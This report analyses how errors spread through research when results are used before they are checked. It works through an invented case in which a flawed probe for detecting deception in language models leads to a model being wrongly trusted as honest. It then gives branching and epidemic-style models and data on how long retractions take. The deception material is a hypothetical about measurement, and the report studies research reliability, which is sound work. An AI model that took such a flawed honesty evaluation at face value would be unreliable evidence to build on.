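# Verification lag and building speed: how research errors compound when results are used before they are checked

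## The argument: building on results before they are checked

Researchers often use measurements, methods, datasets and theorems from earlier work before anyone outside the original team has tested them. If one of those results turns out to be wrong, the work built on it in the meantime may be wrong too. Verification lag is the time between a result becoming available and someone finding out whether it holds. Several writers on automated research, in which AI systems propose ideas, run experiments and write up the findings, worry that automation will speed up building on results more than it speeds up checking them.

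In an invented example, three results build on one another. In result A, a team reports that a probe detects deception in a language model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. In result B, a second team runs the probe over a large pool of texts, discards every text on which the probe signals deception, and recommends the rest as training data. In result C, a third team trains a model on the data B selected and reports that the model is honest, citing B's selection method as its main evidence.

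Now suppose A is wrong. The team took all its examples of deception from role-play prompts, in which the model spoke as a fictional liar, so the probe learned to recognise role-play rather than deception. It still scores well on the team's own test set, because that set has the same flaw.

### Primary errors, inherited errors and dependence

The mistake in A is a primary error, meaning one the team made while deriving the result. The second team ran the probe correctly and the third trained its model correctly, but neither has grounds for its claim. B and C have inherited errors, meaning that their results are wrong or unsupported because something they rely on is wrong. C's claim would be unsupported even if the model happened to be honest.

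In *Is This Correct?*, Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between "primary" and "secondary" errors in their cumulative knowledge process. In this mathematical model, new results build on old ones, some are wrong, and some additions trigger a check of the results beneath them. They say that studies of error in the scientific literature mostly ignore work that is wrong because it relies on wrong prior work, since these dependencies are hard to understand and control.

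In this report, a later result depends on an earlier one if it would lose its support were the earlier one false. A citation alone does not show dependence. A paper that lists A in its introduction among other work on probes loses nothing if A is false. Had the third team tested its model on questions with known answers, without the probe, C might still cite A and B throughout, but its finding that the model was honest would not depend on them. Only its explanation of where the honesty came from would lose its support if A were false. A result can also depend on work it does not cite, as when a team downloads B's filtered texts and so depends on A, even if it has never heard of A.

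### Latency, interval and their ratio

Verification latency is the time from when a result becomes usable to when a check finds it sound or unsound. For A the count begins on the day the team posts its paper and code, which may be long before any journal publishes them. The building interval is the average time before an available result gains a new result that depends on it. The lag ratio compares the two:

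lag ratio = verification latency ÷ building interval

Suppose A appears in January, B in April and C in July, and the following January a fourth team tries the probe on fresh transcripts and finds that it fails. The latency is twelve months and the building interval is three, so the lag ratio is four, and there was time for about four steps of building before anyone knew the probe failed. If AI systems did the research, a new dependent result might arrive every week while the check took three months. Checking would then be four times faster, but building would be thirteen times faster, so the ratio would rise from four to thirteen. If the check took a single day, the ratio would be one seventh, and most results would be checked before anyone built on them.

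Speed by itself therefore does not raise the ratio. If building and checking both became ten times faster, as many results would build on a wrong one before the error was found as do now. Wrong and sound results would both appear ten times as often, so the affected share of the literature would not change.

### Four kinds of check

How long the latency is depends on what counts as a check, and A would fare differently under different ones.

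In peer review, other experts read the paper and judge whether its methods support its claims, but they rarely run any code or experiments. Human reviewers detect fewer errors than people commonly assume, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Language models now do some of this reviewing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers, every automated reviewer had trouble with errors of omission. The same work cites a University of Chicago group whose best configuration found 71.6% of the errors the group had planted. It is unknown how well planted errors represent natural ones, and the ten-paper test did not count false alarms. A's flaw is an omission, since the team never tried the probe on role-play without lying, and a careful reviewer might or might not ask for that comparison.

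Re-running the code means executing the team's own program on its own data, which can take an afternoon if the materials exist. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of 24 automated research systems came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A rerun shows whether the code produces the reported numbers. Machines can do much of this checking. In an experiment described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, automated verifiers with access to execution logs caught nearly all planted execution failures, but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code. A would pass a rerun because its flaw is in the data, and the rerun uses the same data.

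Independent replication is the check that would catch A. Another team tests the claim on its own data, and the probe does not fire on transcripts of real lying that contain no role-play. Replication usually takes far longer than a rerun, and in some fields software cannot remove the wait. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that cell lines need time to grow.

Formal proof is used mainly in mathematics and software. Someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks every step. The check is quick and very reliable, but the work has to be translated into the formal language first, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) adds that formal checks miss overclaims about what a result shows. A flawless proof can establish a slightly different statement from the one its readers care about. Little in A could be formalised anyway, because deception has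 no agreed mathematical definition.

These checks differ in speed and at least as much in detection probability, the chance that a check reveals an error that is there. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a rerun takes an afternoon, reproduces A's accuracy, and misses the error. A is then judged sound and the latency ends, so the lag ratio looks excellent while the error continues to spread. A latency figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which check it refers to.

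### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some results are wrong when they become usable.
2. Later work depends on some of those wrong results.
3. Checks take time, and others can use a result in the meantime.
4. Work that comes to depend on a wrong result in that time inherits the error.
5. Automation shortens the building interval more than it shortens the check.
6. So automation increases the amount of work that inherits an error before anyone finds it.

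Premise 4 needs no evidence, because it follows from what dependence and inherited error mean. The step from premise 5 to a higher lag ratio is arithmetic, because a fraction grows when its denominator shrinks by a larger factor than its numerator. Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false.

The argument also assumes that other things stay equal. If automated researchers made far fewer primary errors than people do, or built mainly on results with good independent support, a higher ratio might do no extra harm. The conclusion also counts affected work only up to the discovery of the error. Correction reach, the share of dependent work that researchers revise or withdraw once they know of the error, determines how much affected work remains afterwards. If the fourth team announces that A's probe fails, C will still stand unchanged until someone notices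 that it depends on that probe.

Premise 1 is hardly in dispute. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A failed replication does not prove the original result false, since conditions differ and small samples can mislead in either direction, but these rates make it unlikely that every original result was sound. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) notes that machine learning benchmark results also often fail to replicate once researchers properly control the settings they choose before training.

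A small experiment within a single AI system offers some evidence for premise 2. *PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a system that answers research questions by gathering intermediate findings and reusing them. On one set of 150 questions, it answered 73.3% correctly when it checked each finding before reuse and 57.3% when it did not. Some of the difference comes from extra effort, because rejected findings sent the system back to do more research, and with the check on it processed more than twice as much text per question. Still, we would expect this result if wrong findings mislead later steps.

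Premise 3 describes ordinary practice, in which a journal may retract a paper years after others began to use it. It is also the premise that an institution could deliberately make false by adopting a gate. A gate is a rule that later work may not use a result until that result has passed a stated check. A strict gate stops anyone from building on unchecked results, but it delays later work.

The remaining premise, premise 5, is the one the argument depends on most, and it has the least direct evidence. Research output is growing. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, an average of one every 2.3 hours. *K2-Horizon* counts 284,486 new submissions to the preprint server arXiv in 2025, 53% more than in 2022. But higher output need not shorten the building interval, since a hundred papers on unrelated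 questions would leave it unchanged.

Checking capacity is also growing. Mo extrapolates that the gap between scientific output and the ability to verify it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The calculation assumes that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while human checking capacity stays constant. But task length is a poor measure of how many results agents produce, and the calculation leaves out the automated reviewers and verifiers that already exist. Google DeepMind, which builds research agents itself, gives a more measured account. It says that agents make ideas easier to generate but do not yet help as much with validation, and that the gap is widening in most disciplines, with mathematics and computer science as the usual exceptions because a computer can do the validating.

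The A-B-C example shows how uncertain premise 5 is. An automated system could probably replicate A in hours, since this takes only some fresh transcripts and a modest amount of computing. The twelve-month delay arose because nobody thought of replicating A, or of leaving out the role-play. Automation might shorten that kind of delay a great deal, or hardly at all if every available AI reviewer overlooks the same comparison. Premise 5 looks much more likely to hold where a check has to wait for an organism to grow, or for one of a few experts to read a long argument.

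### Who has raised the concern

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, come closest to this argument. They argue that an idea can safely stay unverified as long as everyone treats it as speculative. The liability, which they call verification debt, begins when someone uses the unexamined idea in a later claim or decision. They point to OpenAI, which released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts across 372 families of problems while mathematicians were still working through its lengthy manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The released manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some later needed revision or withdrawal.

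*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) uses the same term, verification debt, for claims that pile up unresolved when new work arrives faster than a community can process it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that plausible papers have become easy to produce, while reliable verification remains difficult. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries that automated checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check, and that flawed results may become training data for the next generation of models. These essays and position papers show that the concern is widespread, but they don't show that premise 5 is true.

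### Why it matters for automated alignment research

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend. In automated alignment research, AI systems do some or all of that work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already put automated researchers to work on alignment failures, partly because many of these failures have public benchmarks for measuring success, such as MASK for deception. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten of these failures and cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for how a model misbehaves in deployment.

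A benchmark used this way plays the same role as A's probe. Other researchers optimise against it, so their findings are only about as reliable as the benchmark. This use also spreads measuring tools further than most results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a flaw in a metric passes to all the research that optimises against it. Errors can also spread through the trained models. Suppose researchers use the third team's model as a research assistant because C found it honest. Every later result that relies on the assistant's reports then depends on C, and through C on a probe that recognises role-play, and the papers presenting those results can leave A unmentioned.

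So before anyone goes back to check, an early error in this field can influence a lot of work, including the choice of which models to trust with the next round of research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* raises the related concern that early successes may encourage complacency and leave little margin if the method then fails suddenly.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He expects automation to work best on research that experiments or formal methods can evaluate, and proposes doing a great deal of that research first to help automate the rest safely. The plan sensibly starts with work that is easy to check, but everything built on that work then depends on having correctly judged which work is easy to check. A would have looked like a safe choice to build on because it had a test set, an accuracy figure and code that anyone could run.

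## How the lag before a check sets the amount of affected work

A few lines of arithmetic give a rough estimate of how much work an error affects before anyone finds it. The rates below are invented and no research field follows the formulas exactly, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts. They still show which quantities matter and how much the estimate changes when an assumption changes.

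### A single chain

In a chain, each result builds on the one before it, and one new result appears per building interval. If the first result is wrong, the number of later steps lost before a check finds the error equals the lag ratio, which was four in the probe example.

Later steps can also contain errors of their own. Let e be the chance that a step contains a primary error, and suppose that errors strike steps independently and that a wrong step spoils everything after it. The chance that a chain of n unchecked steps is sound is then

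(1 − e)^n

With e = 5% and n = 20, the chance that the newest result is sound is about 36%, although each step is 95% reliable. If every check works and arrives after the same lag, the number of unchecked steps at the end of the chain always equals the lag ratio. Raising the ratio from four to thirteen, as in the automated version of the probe example, therefore lowers the chance that the newest result is sound from 81% to 51%.

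Real chains may fail less often than the formula predicts. Errors with a common cause tend to cluster, which leaves more chains with no error at all, and a later step sometimes makes up for a wrong one. When *PANINI-DR*, the question-answering system that reuses its own findings, ran without its check before reuse, accuracy on a second set of 200 questions fell from 79.5% to 69.5%. That loss is substantial, but much smaller than the formula gives for twenty unchecked steps.

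### Branching

A useful result often gains several dependents, and each of those can gain dependents of its own. Let b be the building rate, which is one divided by the building interval. If N results are affected, they gain on average bN new dependents per unit of time, so the affected set grows in proportion to its own size. After a fixed lag L its expected size, counting the original, is

exp(bL)

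The product bL is again the lag ratio. With a building interval of four years and a lag of two years, the ratio is 0.5 and the affected set is expected to contain about 1.65 results. About 61% of errors would affect nothing beyond the original. With a building interval of one day and a lag of seven days, the ratio is 7 and the expected size of the set is about 1,100 results, whereas a chain with the same ratio would lose only seven steps. The effect of branching is therefore small when the ratio is well below one but very large when it is well above one.

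Since the expected set depends only on bL, speeding up building and checking by the same factor leaves it unchanged, with or without branching. A field that builds every four years and checks after two years has the same expected set as one that builds every four hours and checks after two hours. Young, Ruschel and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences of delays and imperfect implementation of isolation in epidemic control*, derive a similar rule for infectious disease. In their model, health authorities identify and isolate infectious people after a delay. For diseases with the same reproductive number (the average number of people one case infects), the longest delay that still allows the epidemic to be controlled is inversely proportional to the transmission rate.

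When building speeds up more than checking, the damage depends heavily on the field's starting ratio. Doubling the ratio raises the expected size of the affected set from 1.65 to 2.72 if the ratio starts at 0.5, and from 1,100 to 1.2 million if it starts at 7. The last figure is more than most fields could produce, which suggests that the formula leaves something out.

### When the lag varies

So far every error has waited equally long for its check. In practice some come to light within a week and others after decades. The simplest way to allow for this is to suppose that people find errors at a constant rate m, so that an old undiscovered error is as likely to come to light next month as a new one. The average lag is then 1/m. After t years a fraction exp(−mt) of errors remains undiscovered, and the affected set of each has grown to exp(bt) on average. Averaging over all the possible lags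 gives an expected set of

m / (m − b)

This expected amount of affected work is finite only when m exceeds b, that is, when the average lag is shorter than the building interval. If m is 0.5 a year, the average lag is two years. With b = 0.25, the expected amount is then 2, compared with 1.65 for a fixed two-year lag. With b = 0.45, it is 10, compared with 2.46. So for the same average lag, the expected amount can be about four times as large if the lag varies a lot from one error to the next.

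The errors that take longest to discover account for a disproportionate share of the expected affected work. With b = 0.45, the number of undiscovered errors shrinks at a rate of 0.5 a year while the work affected by each grows at 0.45 a year, so the total work affected by undiscovered errors falls at a rate of only 0.05 a year. Half of the expected affected work comes from errors that stay hidden for more than about fourteen years, though only about one error in a thousand stays hidden that long. With b = 0.25, half comes from the quarter of errors that take longest to discover.

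This pattern is well known outside the study of science. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes Reed and Hughes's mechanism, in which groups grow exponentially and stop at random times. Their final sizes follow a power law, so a few groups are enormous. Applied to errors, the mechanism implies that the largest fraction P of affected sets holds a share P^(1 − b/m) of all affected work. Once b reaches m, nearly all affected work lies in the very largest sets. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19* (2020) uses the same reasoning to explain why case counts were so uneven between counties, as the outbreak had been growing for longer in some than in others. The growth need not be steady. *Stochastic multiplicative processes with reset events* studies a quantity that grows by random factors until a random reset. At the threshold where the average grows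 without limit, the distribution has the same power-law exponent whatever the form of the random growth.

The median lag can therefore lead to a serious underestimate of the damage. In both examples the median is about 1.4 years. With b = 0.45, a wrong result has an expected affected set of 1.87 at that age, but the true average is 10. Estimating the damage requires data on the longest lags, which are the hardest to observe.

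Bertoin (2022), in *A model for an epidemic with contact tracing and cluster isolation*, gives one reason the measured lag can be shorter than the true lag, which he calls a detection paradox. An observer can measure the lag only for cases that have already been found. When the number of cases grows exponentially, a large share of them is always recent, and any recent case that has already been found must have been found quickly. If the number of new errors doubles every year and the true average lag is two years, the errors found so far will have an average lag of only about ten months. The bias disappears if growth is slower than exponential, so it is worst in a fast-growing field, where people would most like to know the lag.

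### When dependents can reveal the error

Under the formula m/(m − b), an error with ten thousand dependents is as likely to be discovered as an error with none. This seems too pessimistic. In the probe example, users might catch the third team's supposedly honest model lying, and someone might trace the fault back through the filtered texts to the probe.

In Bertoin's epidemic model, every contagious person has a constant chance of testing positive, and one positive test isolates everyone the authorities can link to that person through traceable contacts. If all contacts are traceable, the average group has 1 + b/m members when it is detected. This average is always finite because a larger group has more members who might test positive, so the authorities find it sooner. The table compares the three assumptions, each with an average lag of two years for a single result.

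| Building interval | Fixed lag | Random lag, only the original can reveal the error | Random lag, any affected result can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (b = 0.25) | 1.65 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.2 years (b = 0.45) | 2.46 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 1 year (b = 1) | 7.39 | no finite average | 3 |

The last column assumes that anyone who finds a failure can identify its cause and all the other work it affects. Bertoin relaxes the second assumption by making some contacts untraceable. An untraceable contact starts a new group, which keeps spreading after the authorities have isolated the old one. The epidemic is certain to end only if the detection rate is at least as high as the rate of untraceable infections. If one dependence in five were untraceable, building could be up to five times as fast as detection and the error would eventually stop spreading. A team that downloads filtered texts without knowing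 which probe filtered them would be an untraceable contact.

Bertoin calls his model oversimplified and probably unrealistic for practical use. Research is less favourable than his epidemic in one respect, because a failed result does not reveal which of its ancestors caused the failure. In the cumulative knowledge process of Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, some new results trigger a check of their ancestors, but each check goes back only a limited distance. Most fields probably belong somewhere between the last two columns, nearer the right-hand one where wrong results lead to visible failures, as in engineering, and nearer the middle one where a wrong result only makes later papers wrong.

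### Limited capacity

Exponential growth also needs people and computers to produce the results. If every result in a field, sound or unsound, gained one new dependent a day, the number of results would multiply by 2.7 every day, and no field has the staff or compute to keep that up for long.

Suppose instead that an automated laboratory starts with 1,000 results and adds 1,000 a day, and that each new result builds on one earlier result picked at random. The building interval is one day at first, but it lengthens as the stock grows because the same number of new results is spread over more earlier ones. After seven days the stock has grown from 1,000 to 8,000, and the expected affected set of an error in the original stock has grown in proportion, from one result to eight. The branching formula gave 1,100 for the same initial interval and lag. With constant output, then, the expected affected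 set is the same size as in a simple chain, which is the original result plus one for each unit of the initial lag ratio.

Eight is too low if results typically rely on several others. Celik and Al-Hashimi call a research programme with many interdependent claims a mesh, and point out that revising one assumption there may send several connected claims back for review. Let each new result rely on d earlier ones and fail if any of them fails. For an initial lag ratio R, the expected set is then roughly

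(1 + R/d)^d

as long as affected results remain a small part of the stock. With R = 7 and d = 3 this is about 37. As d increases the figure climbs towards exp(R), so the branching formula is best read as an upper limit for a field with constant output and random building.

Researchers crowd around exciting results rather than choosing at random what to build on, so a wrong but exciting result can keep a short building interval for a while by drawing effort away from the rest of the field. The total still cannot exceed what the field produces before the check, which in the invented laboratory is 7,000 results in a week. Limited capacity therefore prevents runaway growth, but a longer lag or a shorter initial building interval still increases the amount of affected work. Epidemics have a similar ceiling. In the model by Young and colleagues, an uncontained outbreak settles at a steady level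 of infection because the supply of healthy people is finite.

Fading interest also limits the amount of affected work. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) describes an analysis of retracted papers, which had often circulated widely in the news and on social media but had typically stopped attracting attention before they were retracted. Online attention is a poor measure of scientific dependence, but if building follows a similar course, b falls as a result ages, and the last years of a long lag do less harm than the formulas suggest. If each affected result gains only half a dependent on average before people lose interest, an error that nobody ever finds affects 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 results in all. Datasets and measuring tools may be an exception, because people can keep using them daily long after the paper that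 introduced them has stopped attracting attention.

The estimate is also very sensitive to what counts as building. The rate b should include only work that depends on the result, and many citing papers do not. If only one citing paper in ten did, calculating the building interval from citations would overstate the lag ratio tenfold. In the fast example, the true ratio would be 0.7 instead of 7, and the expected set size would be 2 instead of 1,100.

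Faster checking helps only with errors that somebody eventually finds. Young and colleagues calculate a similar limit for outbreaks, which authorities can stop only if they identify more than 1 − 1/r of cases, where r is the reproductive number. For the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Sierra Leone, with r = 2.5, that threshold is 60%. Authorities who identified 80% of cases would have about three and a half days to isolate each one. If they identified only half, they could not stop the outbreak even by isolating those cases instantly.

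### Published models of false claims

Other researchers have built delays into models of how ideas and falsehoods spread. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) reviews several models for scientific ideas, including one by Price in which knowledge grows with a time lag. *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a delay and a fact-checked group to an epidemic model of rumours.

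*The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2020) presents the model closest to the question here. It simulates a population in which one person starts with a false finding and people meet in random pairs. The false finding passes to anyone who has not heard it, but a retraction passes only to people who already believe the finding, since others are assumed to have no interest in it. Delaying the retraction generally increases the number of people who ever hold the false belief. But when people share news only for a limited time, a later retraction can leave fewer false beliefs at the end, because an early retraction reaches few believers and dies out, while a late one spreads quickly through a population of believers.

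Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested a prediction of this model on 5,256 retracted papers. They matched each paper with unretracted ones from the same year, journal and discipline that had the same number of citations up to the retraction. In the five years after retraction, highly cited papers lost more citations relative to their matches than less cited papers did. Their proportional drop was mostly larger too, but the difference between the two most cited groups was not statistically significant.

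This is decent evidence that corrections to well-known findings spread further, but it does not justify checking late. The study compared papers by how widely researchers had cited them, not by how long their retraction took. The simulation also counts beliefs, which a single conversation can correct. A result built on a false finding is harder to repair because somebody has to redo the work, and there is more work to redo by the time a late retraction spreads well.

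In protein databases, labels have been copied before anyone checked them. Biologists have tested only a small part of the proteins in these databases experimentally, and automated pipelines label many of the others by copying the description of a similar sequence. A wrong label can therefore pass from entry to entry. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* develops a probabilistic theory of this process. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* examined 37 enzyme families and found evidence that errors propagate and had become more common. According to *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, which summarises that work, about 40% of the sequences submitted in 2005 carried a wrong label, compared with none in 1993. Most of the mistakes confused related enzyme families but got the overall function right, and one of the databases,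 Swiss-Prot, had very few wrong labels. The rise is consistent with errors spreading before they are checked, but it does not isolate the effect of lag, since the pipelines may also have made more primary errors as they took on less familiar sequences.

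## How long human science takes to find and withdraw wrong results

Researchers have refuted some wrong results within weeks and taken decades to refute others. Part of this variation comes from people measuring to different endpoints. Verification latency ends when a check finds a result unsound, but most available data record a later event, retraction, when a journal publishes a notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper.

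A wrong result usually goes through four stages before it is retracted. Someone begins to doubt it. That person or someone else reports the problem to the journal or in public. The editors investigate and decide what to do. Then the journal publishes a retraction notice. The decisive check often happens at the first stage, but most people who use the result don't learn of the problem until the notice appears, and they can keep building on the result until then.

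### Doubts and reports

The time before anyone doubts a result is the hardest delay to measure, because people rarely record when their doubts began. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, describe PhD students who try to replicate a published result before building on it, fail, and suspect that they made a mistake. Hardly anyone else learns of these failed replications.

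*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) covers 891 papers that the team considered potentially untrustworthy and reported to editors and publishers. The team sent its first letters in November 2017, and 157 of the papers had appeared in or before 2010, so more than one in six had been available for about seven years or longer before the team reported them.

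Other readers may have complained earlier without result. The Retraction Watch news article *‘We badly need to change processes’* (2019) covers the case of Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto, whose misconduct may affect more than 300 publications. In 2013, one group of critics sent a journal a detailed statistical analysis of 33 of Sato and Iwamoto's clinical trial reports. Others had written to journals between 2004 and 2007, but no journal had acted.

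Public criticism also misses many retracted papers. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, collected 887 retracted papers on microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate genes. Only 435 of them had attracted attention on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, so a researcher who looked up the other 452 there would have found no warning.

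### Editors' decisions

The best-known figure for how long the editorial stage takes is a median of 38 months, from the women's health letters. By the end of April 2024, editors had decided on 263 of the 891 papers, about 30%. They had settled only 13% of cases within a year.

The median is easy to misread. In their abstract, Shivantha and colleagues attach it to papers with a decision, but they calculated it from a Kaplan–Meier curve, which also uses the undecided cases. The method estimates the share of papers still waiting t months after the report as

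S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to t at which decisions arrived. Here d is the number of decisions at that time and n is the number of papers that had waited at least that long without one. A paper reported a year before the study ended counts as waiting for twelve months and then drops out of the calculation. The median is the time at which S(t) falls to one half.

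The median wait among decided papers alone was almost certainly shorter than 38 months. Of the 263 decisions, 106 concerned papers that the team had reported in 2022 or later, and none of those could have waited longer than 28 months. The published 38-month figure estimates how long a newly reported paper will wait, which is more useful for a study of lag but depends heavily on the early reports. Only papers reported before March 2021 could have waited 38 months by the end of the study, and the team had sent 83 of its 891 reports before 2021. The method assumes that editors will handle the later reports at the same pace, so 38 months is too short if a growing backlog of complaints has slowed them down.

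One group of critics also picked out all the papers in the sample, mostly for signs of unreliable data, so the sample may not show how editors treat ordinary mistakes. The critics' judgement seems to have been good, since 152 of the 263 decisions were retractions and 75 were expressions of concern, which warn that a paper may be unreliable. Editors found no need for action in 30 cases.

Some journals decide much faster than others. The estimated median time to a decision was 7 months at the publisher Karger, which received nine reports, and 42 months at Elsevier, which received 204. Retraction Watch's *Give or take a year or two* (2024) describes a critic who reported papers to two journals. One journal retracted after six months and the other after about two years, although the critic thought the problems could be seen without complex detective work.

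Part of the delay comes from investigations outside the journal. Shivantha and colleagues note that the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals have agreed to follow, recommends an investigation by the authors' own institution and sets no time limits. Papers can remain unresolved even after an investigation ends. Retraction Watch's *A university's three-year battle to retract papers with fake data* (2024) reports that the University of Maryland completed an internal investigation in January 2020 and alerted journals to 11 papers in 2021. More than three years after those alerts, editors had retracted two papers and corrected three, but had not resolved the other six. A British parliamentary committee recommended in 2023 that publishers assess a concern and respond within two months.

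Editors have some reason for caution, since a retraction can itself be a mistake. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found 98 reinstatements and 46,087 retractions in the publishers' records, or about one reinstatement for every 470 retractions. Careful investigations may partly explain why the number is so low.

A journal can warn readers while it investigates a paper by publishing an expression of concern. In the microRNA study, Zhu and colleagues found an earlier correction or expression of concern for only 40 of their 887 papers. For those 40, the median time from the first notice to the retraction was 8.9 months, and the longest was more than six years. Expressions of concern make up 27% of the publisher SAGE's entries in the Retraction Watch database, compared with 5% across all ten publishers.

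The whole process can also be fairly quick. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentions a paper on cardiac stem cells that *BMJ* retracted within months of outside critics pointing out a mismatch in its data.

### From publication to retraction

Larger studies measure the whole interval from publication to retraction rather than its separate stages. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) used the open index OpenAlex to analyse more than 107 million journal and conference papers published from 1992 to 2021. Journals had retracted about 31,000 of them. For retracted papers from the last decade of that period, the median lag was about 2.0 years (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.0 years).

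The estimate for the whole interval (two years) is shorter than the estimate for the editors' part alone (more than three) because the two cover different cases. Studies of retractions include only cases that ended in one, while the 38-month estimate also takes account of complaints still waiting for an answer. Many retractions also begin with a publisher's search of its own archive, which needs no outside complaint. The whole interval is longer when critics have to push for action. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes 172 papers that critics reported in 2019. When editors acted, their notices appeared on average five years after publication, by which time citations to such papers were typically at or near their peak.

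The median lag for papers published in 1992 was about 21 years, so the lag appears to have fallen sharply. Venturini and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of faster detection. Some of it probably is, but the same pattern would appear if journals had simply begun to retract many more papers in the 2010s. A 1992 paper retracted in 2013 has a lag of 21 years even if the journal acted soon after someone complained. Lags for recent papers are biased downward because the data end in October 2025. No paper from 2021 can yet show a lag of five years, and the slowest retractions of papers from that year are still to come.

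Fast growth in the number of bad papers also shortens the measured lag, as in the detection paradox that Bertoin described for epidemics. Venturini and colleagues estimate that the share of papers that journals eventually retract doubles every 5.6 years. If the number of bad papers grew at that rate and the true average lag were two years, the average lag among errors found so far would be about 1.6 years.

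Vettori and Iudici (2026), in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, found no clear improvement in the lag over time. Across 381 retracted rheumatology papers, the median was 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 months in 2010–2019 and 17 months in 2020–2023, and the differences were not statistically significant. The overall median was 18 months, close to the two years in the much larger study.

In their data, 31% of the rheumatology retractions took more than 36 months, 18% took more than 60, and the longest took 223 months, or more than 18 years. If editors retracted bad papers at a constant rate and half were gone after 18 months, a quarter would remain after 36 months and about 10% after 60. Slow cases, which account for a disproportionate share of the expected damage, are therefore more common than they would be at a constant rate.

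Median times to retraction vary far more between publishers than between fields. Oppenlaender calculated the publisher medians from Retraction Watch records from 1997 to early 2026. The engineering society IEEE had a median of 41 days and the computing society ACM 189 days. Hindawi, Elsevier, Springer Nature, IOS Press, Taylor & Francis and SAGE fell between 480 and 818 days. Wiley's median was 940 days, and PLoS had the longest at 1,568 days, or 4.3 years.

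PLoS's median time to retraction is almost forty times IEEE's, but bulk retractions make the medians a poor measure of how fast each publisher finds errors. Nearly all of IEEE's retractions concern conference papers, and 9,526 of its 10,094 notices give little or no information about the reason. At ACM, 347 of 354 retractions came in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two sets of conference proceedings, mostly over compromised peer review. When a publisher withdraws hundreds of papers because of one scheme, a single discovery counts hundreds of times in the median. IEEE and Hindawi, which has also retracted papers in bulk, together account for 47% of the retractions in the comparison, so a pooled median would largely reflect how those two publishers work.

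### Honest errors and misconduct

Retraction data mix honest mistakes with fabricated data, plagiarism and fake peer review. Studies of individual fields disagree on whether honest mistakes come to light sooner. Vettori and Iudici compared retracted rheumatology papers with 15,308 retractions from the rest of medicine. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* (Contreras-Muñoz, Zahn-Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) examined 408 retracted papers and classified the cause of each from its retraction notice.

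| Sample | Measure | Misconduct | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatology, 381 papers | Median | 18 months | 13 months |
| Other medicine, 15,308 papers | Median | 18 months | 13 months |
| Nursing, 408 papers | Mean | 17 months | 28 months |

The figures for misconduct are nearly the same, so the disagreement is mainly about honest error. Honest errors account for only 6.1% of the nursing retractions, or about 25 papers, and a few very slow cases can raise the mean of such a small group. Means and medians also differ greatly in this kind of data. A quarter of the rheumatology papers retracted for honest error took 47 months or longer, so their mean must be well above the 13-month median.

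Hindawi's bulk retractions affect the nursing comparison too. In 2023 it withdrew 254 of the nursing papers, 247 of them over compromised peer review, and most of the papers retracted that year had appeared only the year before. Contreras-Muñoz and colleagues note that this strongly influenced the average for misconduct. By a rough calculation, if those 247 papers had an average lag of 1 to 1.2 years, the remaining misconduct cases averaged about 1.9 to 2.4 years, close to the 2.33 years for honest error. Hindawi's retractions may therefore account for most of the difference in nursing.

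In the large medical sample, which is better evidence, honest errors are retracted sooner than fraud. One plausible reason is that researchers who notice their own mistake can ask for a retraction, while those who invented their data have good reason to resist one. The publisher seems to affect the delay at least as much as the cause does. *Correction of the scientific production*, an analysis of 4,844 retractions in the medical index PubMed, found that the median lag for mistakes ranged from 9 months at one publisher to 43 months at another.

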